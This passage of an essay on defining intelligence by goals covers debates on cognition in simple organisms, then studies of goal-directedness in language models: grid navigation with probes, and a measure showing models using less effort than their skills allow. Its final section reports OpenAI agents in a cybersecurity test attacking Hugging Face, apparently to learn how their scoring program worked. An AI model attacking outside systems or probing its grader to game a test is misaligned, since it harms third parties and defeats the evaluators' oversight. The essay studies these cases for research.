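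This shows that the worm's body stores something like a target. But a thermostat also stores a target that can differ from the room's temperature, and the experiment provides no evidence that the worm can represent one thing in two ways, as Lois Lane does. The critics have the better argument about cognition in Adams's demanding sense. The goal definition of intelligence is less demanding, since it requires only a goal and some success in reaching it. The worm's goal is easier to identify than most, because no designer chose it and the worm plainly benefits from having a head.

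Adams also held that bacteria and plants respond inflexibly to their surroundings. Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, disputes this for plants, citing evidence of anticipation, learning and memory. Experiments can address this dispute, unlike the question of what "cognition" means, and the barium worms are evidence against extending Adams's claim to animal tissues.

In Chis-Ciure and Levin's account, the philosopher Carrie Figdor (2022) objects on evolutionary grounds to a "freewheeling use of functional ascriptions". Biologists identify a trait partly by its history, and Figdor thinks cognitive functions evolved together with the particular materials that carry them out. If so, we cannot simply take the concept of memory from mammals and apply it to amoebae.

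Chis-Ciure and Levin give two replies. The first, close to Dennett's view, is that describing a system in cognitive terms is a claim about which methods for predicting and controlling it will work, and that researchers should judge the description by the discoveries it leads to. The second is that their problem spaces include measured facts about the organism's material, such as how much tension a membrane can stand. The first reply is more persuasive, since measuring the materials of two organisms does not show that they share a function. But Figdor's point is also a weaker objection to claims about intelligence than to claims about memory. We can compare how well bats and insects fly even though their wings evolved separately. Amoebae and flatworms extend the case from neurons to other living cells, but they do not show that intelligence is independent of material in general, and they add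 no evidence about silicon.

The psychologist Ignacio Loy and colleagues raised a more practical problem in 2021, when they reviewed experiments on learning by association, such as Pavlov's dogs learning that a bell means food, in single-celled organisms including the bacterium *E. coli* and the slime mould *Physarum*. Some of the results had clear limits, and others had failed to replicate. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that such experiments are difficult and welcome the correction, but also quote the biologist Lars Chittka's view that no clear line separates simple learning from cognition. Chittka may be right, but his view does not make a result reliable if other laboratories fail to reproduce it. The calculation for the amoeba does not depend on those results, because a cell can follow a chemical to its food without having learnt to do so.

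## A language model on a grid: attributing goals to current AI

A language model's goal is much less obvious than that of an amoeba looking for food or a flatworm regrowing its head. The model takes a piece of text and calculates a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next in a huge collection of text. To write a reply, a computer picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

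A trained system need not pursue whatever its training rewarded, so a language model trained to predict text may not have that as its goal. Natural selection favoured people who had many children, yet few people try to have as many as possible. Developers also train chatbots further, for example to be helpful and harmless, so they are not shaped by prediction alone. *ChatGPT is bullshit* calls goals the most obvious difference between a language model and a human mind, since people want food, have social relationships and pursue projects, most of which have little to do with language.

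### A definition without goals

One response is to define intelligence without goals. *On the Definition of Intelligence* argues that Legg and Hutter's definition is hard to apply to image-generating programs because they often have no clear environment, goal or reward. The paper instead defines intelligence as "the ability, given entities exemplifying a concept, to generate entities exemplifying the same concept".

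To test this ability, judges give each item a score between 0 and 1. The system passes if no judge's scores for the new items differ from the scores for the originals by more than a chosen tolerance, *ε*. Suppose the concept is images in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli. If the judges give real Ghibli images an average of 0.95 and ChatGPT's images 0.90, the gap is 0.05. ChatGPT passes if *ε* is 0.1 but fails if it is 0.01.

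Goals remain as a special case, in which the concept is "behaviour that earns the most reward in this environment". Someone must also choose the concept and the judges, just as Legg and Hutter's testers must choose the rewards. More seriously, the test can be too easy. A photocopier would pass at any tolerance, because its copies would get the same scores as the original images. The paper accepts that a system can be intelligent even if it relies on memory, and it counts a species producing offspring as an expression of intelligence. Anyone who agrees with Block about the lookup table will find this much too generous.

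### From predicting text to acting in a loop

A language model is easier to describe as having a goal when it acts in a loop. A program gives the model a task and a description of the current situation. The model writes out its reasoning and chooses an action, the program carries out the action, and the model receives a description of the result. This repeats until the task is finished or time runs out. The model has not changed, but it now has an environment that supplies observations and responds to its actions, as in Legg and Hutter's framework. There is also a goal to measure success against, although, like the torpedo's, it comes from someone else.

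Developers call such systems agents, but Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition. OpenAI's definition emphasises accomplishing tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasises the model's direction of its own process and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent treat goal-directed behaviour as one of five dimensions along which systems can vary, alongside interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy and consistency over time.

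How goal-directed a system appears therefore depends on its design as well as the underlying model. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, point out that developers choose how much a system remembers, how far ahead it plans and which tools it can use without permission. Depending on these choices, the same model might retain its task for only one reply or keep working on it for days. They propose scoring systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence, then averaging the scores, but they have not yet tested whether different judges would agree.

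### Crossing a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a language model in a situation much like that of Orseau and colleagues' triangle. The model was GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. It received the whole grid as text, with symbols for walls, open cells, its own position and the goal. It then moved up, down, left or right, one cell at a time.

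The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells a side, and each had one of six levels of obstacles, from open space to a maze. For each combination of size and obstacle level, the researchers generated 10 grids and ran the model 10 times on each. They stopped a run once the model had made one and a half times as many moves as the shortest path required.

The model made a best possible move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. It always did so on grids without obstacles, but only 67 per cent of the time in mazes. This is roughly what we would expect of something that is trying to reach a goal and finds some grids harder than others.

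The model might also succeed on many grids through a simple habit, such as usually going right. To test this, Arghal and colleagues reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, swapped rows with columns, and exchanged the start and the goal. These changes don't make a grid harder, and the model's performance showed no statistically significant difference. The goal therefore predicts the model's moves better than any fixed preference for a direction would.

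The researchers then added a locked door and a key. When the model needed the key to reach the goal, it succeeded in all 100 runs, collecting the key first and then going through the door. They also removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in about 99 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent. Of its suboptimal moves, 75 per cent took it towards the key.

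In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent on the same grid without the key.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learnt to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in its instructions. We could describe the behaviour as pursuing a second, weaker goal of collecting keys, or as a mistake in pursuing its only goal. Armstrong and Mindermann described this ambiguity between an agent's goals and how well it plans. More experiments could help distinguish the two. For example, if the model still went for the key after being told that keys were worthless, a simple misunderstanding would be less likely.

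### Looking for a map and a plan

An agent can also pursue a goal sensibly but have a false picture of its surroundings, like the salmon swimming towards a dried-up stream. To find out what picture GPT-OSS-20B had, Arghal and colleagues examined its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained a separate small neural network, called a *probe*, to predict a cell's contents from these activations and the cell's coordinates.

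The probe was right for about 70 per cent of cells, and for up to 76 per cent on grids 11 cells a side. It usually labelled the goal's true cell correctly, but also labelled several neighbouring cells as the goal. Its single best guess was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids. It did worse at locating walls. The model seems to have something like a rough map of where it is and where it should go.

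A simpler probe, which could only take a weighted sum of the activations, was right for just 39 per cent of cells on the 11-cell grids. The activations therefore contain the information, but not in an easily readable form, and the more powerful probe may itself be assembling part of the map.

The researchers next checked whether the model's moves made sense on its own map by comparing them with the best moves on the map that the probe had produced.

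| Cells a side | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Wrong moves on the real grid that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97% | 90% | 48% |
| 9 | 95% | 88% | 42% |
| 11 | 84% | 77% | 74% |
| 13 | 79% | 79% | 65% |
| 15 | 79% | 79% | 60% |

The last column shows that, on average, 58 per cent of the model's mistakes were sensible moves according to the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but some matches would happen by chance, because two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid. The real grid also predicted the model's moves at least as well overall as the decoded map did. The researchers got better predictions when they allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, but this also makes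 it easier for a move to fit one of them.

They also looked for plans, using another network to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The network predicted all ten at once, so it could not base later guesses on earlier ones. It got the first move right 66 per cent of the time with activations from after the model's written reasoning, and 42 per cent with activations from before it. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

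The earlier activations were more useful for predicting longer plans. From them, the network predicted the first five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is a low standard, though, because someone who knew only that the goal lay below and to the right could choose between two moves each time, and on an open grid might get all five right about 3 per cent of the time. The activations seem to contain more information than that, but not a detailed route.

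The probe's accuracy in reading the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent after the model had reasoned. Arghal and colleagues think reasoning shifts the model's activations from a general picture of the grid towards information about the next move.

Probes add to the behavioural evidence because they can help to distinguish an agent with an inaccurate map of the grid from one that isn't trying to reach the goal. But the model may not use a map that a probe can read. To test whether it did, the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a grid where the agent or goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the description of the grid or immediately before the move. Replacing them in a single layer, at the places where the probe had read the map, had no effect, so the link between the map and the moves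 remains a correlation.

We also need behavioural evidence to interpret what a probe finds. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that researchers cannot identify an internal state as a belief or desire without it. A pattern that matches the goal's position might represent that position as the model's goal, or only as the place where a letter appears in the text. To tell which, we have to know how the pattern affects what the model does.

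GPT-OSS-20B is much weaker than the best current models, so its error rates are a poor guide to theirs. Arghal and colleagues briefly tested a stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, on grids where most cells stayed hidden until the agent came near. Like the small model, it revisited places unnecessarily and headed for dead ends it had already seen. The researchers suspect that developers had not trained these models on similar problems. Newer models may do better, and failing at an unfamiliar kind of maze would not show that a model lacked goals in other tasks.

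### Able but not trying

Poor performance may mean that a system cannot do something or that it does not make the effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as how far a system uses the abilities it has for the goal it is given:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result its abilities allow − random result)

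A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres high. Choosing at random gives an average height of 16 centimetres. Two models both build towers that average 16.8 centimetres. The first measures blocks well enough that it could have averaged 17.6, so it scores 0.8 ÷ 1.6 = 0.5. The second measures badly and could not have done better than 16.8, so it scores 1. Maximum entropy goal-directedness would not distinguish the two models, because it depends only on what a system does.

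To estimate how well a model could do given its abilities, the researchers tested each skill separately and then simulated an agent with exactly those skills doing the whole task. All four tasks took place in a text-based world of three, four or five blocks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two | Estimating a block's height |
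| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Choose two equal towers and build them | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, then choose and build two equal towers | All of these |

Each measurement had a typical random error of 10 per cent, but a model could repeat measurements without limit. Averaging 16 measurements of an 8-centimetre block reduces the typical error from 0.8 centimetres to 0.2. In the plan-and-execute and combined tasks, the program also replaced about one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia.

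Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score, but both seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and the combined task. They scored very highly on the plan-and-execute task although neither did it perfectly, so most of their errors there reflected limited ability. GPT-4o, by contrast, did not make full use of its ability. It was almost perfect at building a given arrangement, but did no better than the other models when building was part of the larger task.

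The clearest sign of low effort was that every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The length of the text the models had to process did not explain the drop. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any more.

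Encouragement helped Gemini 2.0 Flash only a little. It did worse when the researchers told it that its answer did not matter. It did better when they told it to "really go for it", but even then it performed well below what its skills allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable property of each model, at least in this small world.

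It is less clear that this property is willingness. A model might measure well but underestimate how much accuracy the larger task needs, which would be a failure of planning. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning and found that the general approach was nearly always right, so poor planning probably explains only part of the gap. The models may also have had another goal. Developers often train them to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and the researchers acknowledge that this could conflict with careful measuring. Stopping after one measurement would then serve the goal of being quick at the expense of the assigned one.

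This matters for any definition of intelligence as success at goals. Legg and Hutter's measure gives the same score to a system that cannot do a task and one that can but doesn't try. Someone who wants to know what a system might do in other circumstances needs to distinguish the two cases.

The researchers ran their tests in March and April 2025, so the models are now old and their ranking is mainly of historical interest. The method would work just as well for newer models. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

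### What does a chatbot want?

Even if a goal predicts what a model does, philosophers disagree about whether the model really has that goal. According to *interpretationism*, a close relative of Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use this idea to question the view that language models only pass on what people have written, as a printing press does. That view can explain the meaning of much of a model's new text, but it has difficulty explaining how a name that the model makes up for something new can refer to that thing. The difficulty disappears if the model intends the name to refer to it.

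Lederman and Mahowald stress that, under interpretationism, very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires, and that having them does not require consciousness or even intelligence. David Chalmers, quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), agrees that language models plausibly have beliefs and desires if interpretationism is correct.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied the theory to ChatGPT in a 2025 guide to what ChatGPT wants. They think we should first ask which system we are interpreting. One model may help one person argue for a new tax while helping another argue against it, so a single set of desires for the whole model would be contradictory. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein explains that he and Lederman treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. On this view, each of Arghal and colleagues'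 runs would have its own agent, which wanted to reach the goal on that run's grid.

This avoids the contradiction and fits the way instructions change what a model does. But it doesn't explain why the attraction to useless keys appeared across many separate runs. That tendency belongs to the model the runs share, so a full account of an agent's goals has to include what it inherits from training as well as what happens in the conversation.

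Christian List wants to go further than interpretationism. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he argues that if we *need* to treat a system as an agent to explain what it does, this is evidence that it really is one, but is not what makes it one. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains what they observe, but they don't think gravity consists in being a good explanation.

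The main objection List considers is that a language model may be a "stochastic parrot", which produces statistically likely text without stable beliefs behind it and so might, for example, give different answers to different users. List's reply draws on Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that an accurate picture of the world can help a system predict text. Training a model to predict text might therefore give it beliefs as a by-product, and researchers have to find out whether it has. A critic may add that the model is just an algorithm. List answers that people are just cells at one level of description, but we still need their goals to explain why they vote or go to work.

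The two views differ over whether a probe's result could count against the model having a goal. If Arghal and colleagues had found no trace of a map, a strict interpretationist would still have said that the model wanted to reach the goal, because its behaviour would have been the same. List could have treated the missing map as a reason for doubt. The lookup table raised the same disagreement about outcome and process. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers both whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. Since the small model seems to have a rough map, both views support attributing a goal to it on the grid, although List's case would be stronger if changing the map reliably changed the model's moves.

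A third view is that the model only plays a character. An actor who plays Macbeth does not want to be king of Scotland, and a model that writes "I want to help you" may likewise be continuing the lines of a helpful assistant. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) defends the related view that talking with a chatbot involves a kind of make-believe. Goldstein replies that different characters are different agents, each with its own beliefs and desires, and that people arrive at the idea of role play by looking for one set of desires for the whole model.

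Comparing a language model to an actor helps predict its behaviour, because a goal that belongs to a role may disappear when the instructions change. The comparison is less useful as an argument that the model isn't intelligent. A model that wins at chess while playing the part of a champion has actually won, even though an actor in the same part would lose to a real champion. If intelligence is success at goals, we can count that win without deciding whether the model really wanted to win or was only playing a role.

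### Ascribing a motive to OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and from Redwood Research access to records of what the agents did and wrote. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to want mainly to find out how the program that scored their test worked, and not to steal the answers.

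The evidence was mostly the agents' written reasoning. The investigators used other AI systems to read the records of 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour and label each agent's motives, allowing more than one. The systems labelled 97 agents as wanting information about the scoring program or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. When they had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scoring program for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. Many agents had also become convinced that their own task was impossible.

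This is more evidence than anyone has about a mouse's goals, since a mouse cannot write down its reasons. But METR warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. Written reasoning may also leave out some of what influences a model. Joining the attack could serve either motive, so we can't tell from that decision alone which was stronger.

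Everitt and colleagues' measure would not have settled it either, because it covers only the goal that someone assigns. Researchers could test METR's explanation without relying on what the agents wrote. In a properly isolated test, they could give one group of similar agents a full description of the scoring program but no solutions, and another group the solutions but no description. If the first group stopped searching and the second carried on, the result would support METR's explanation.
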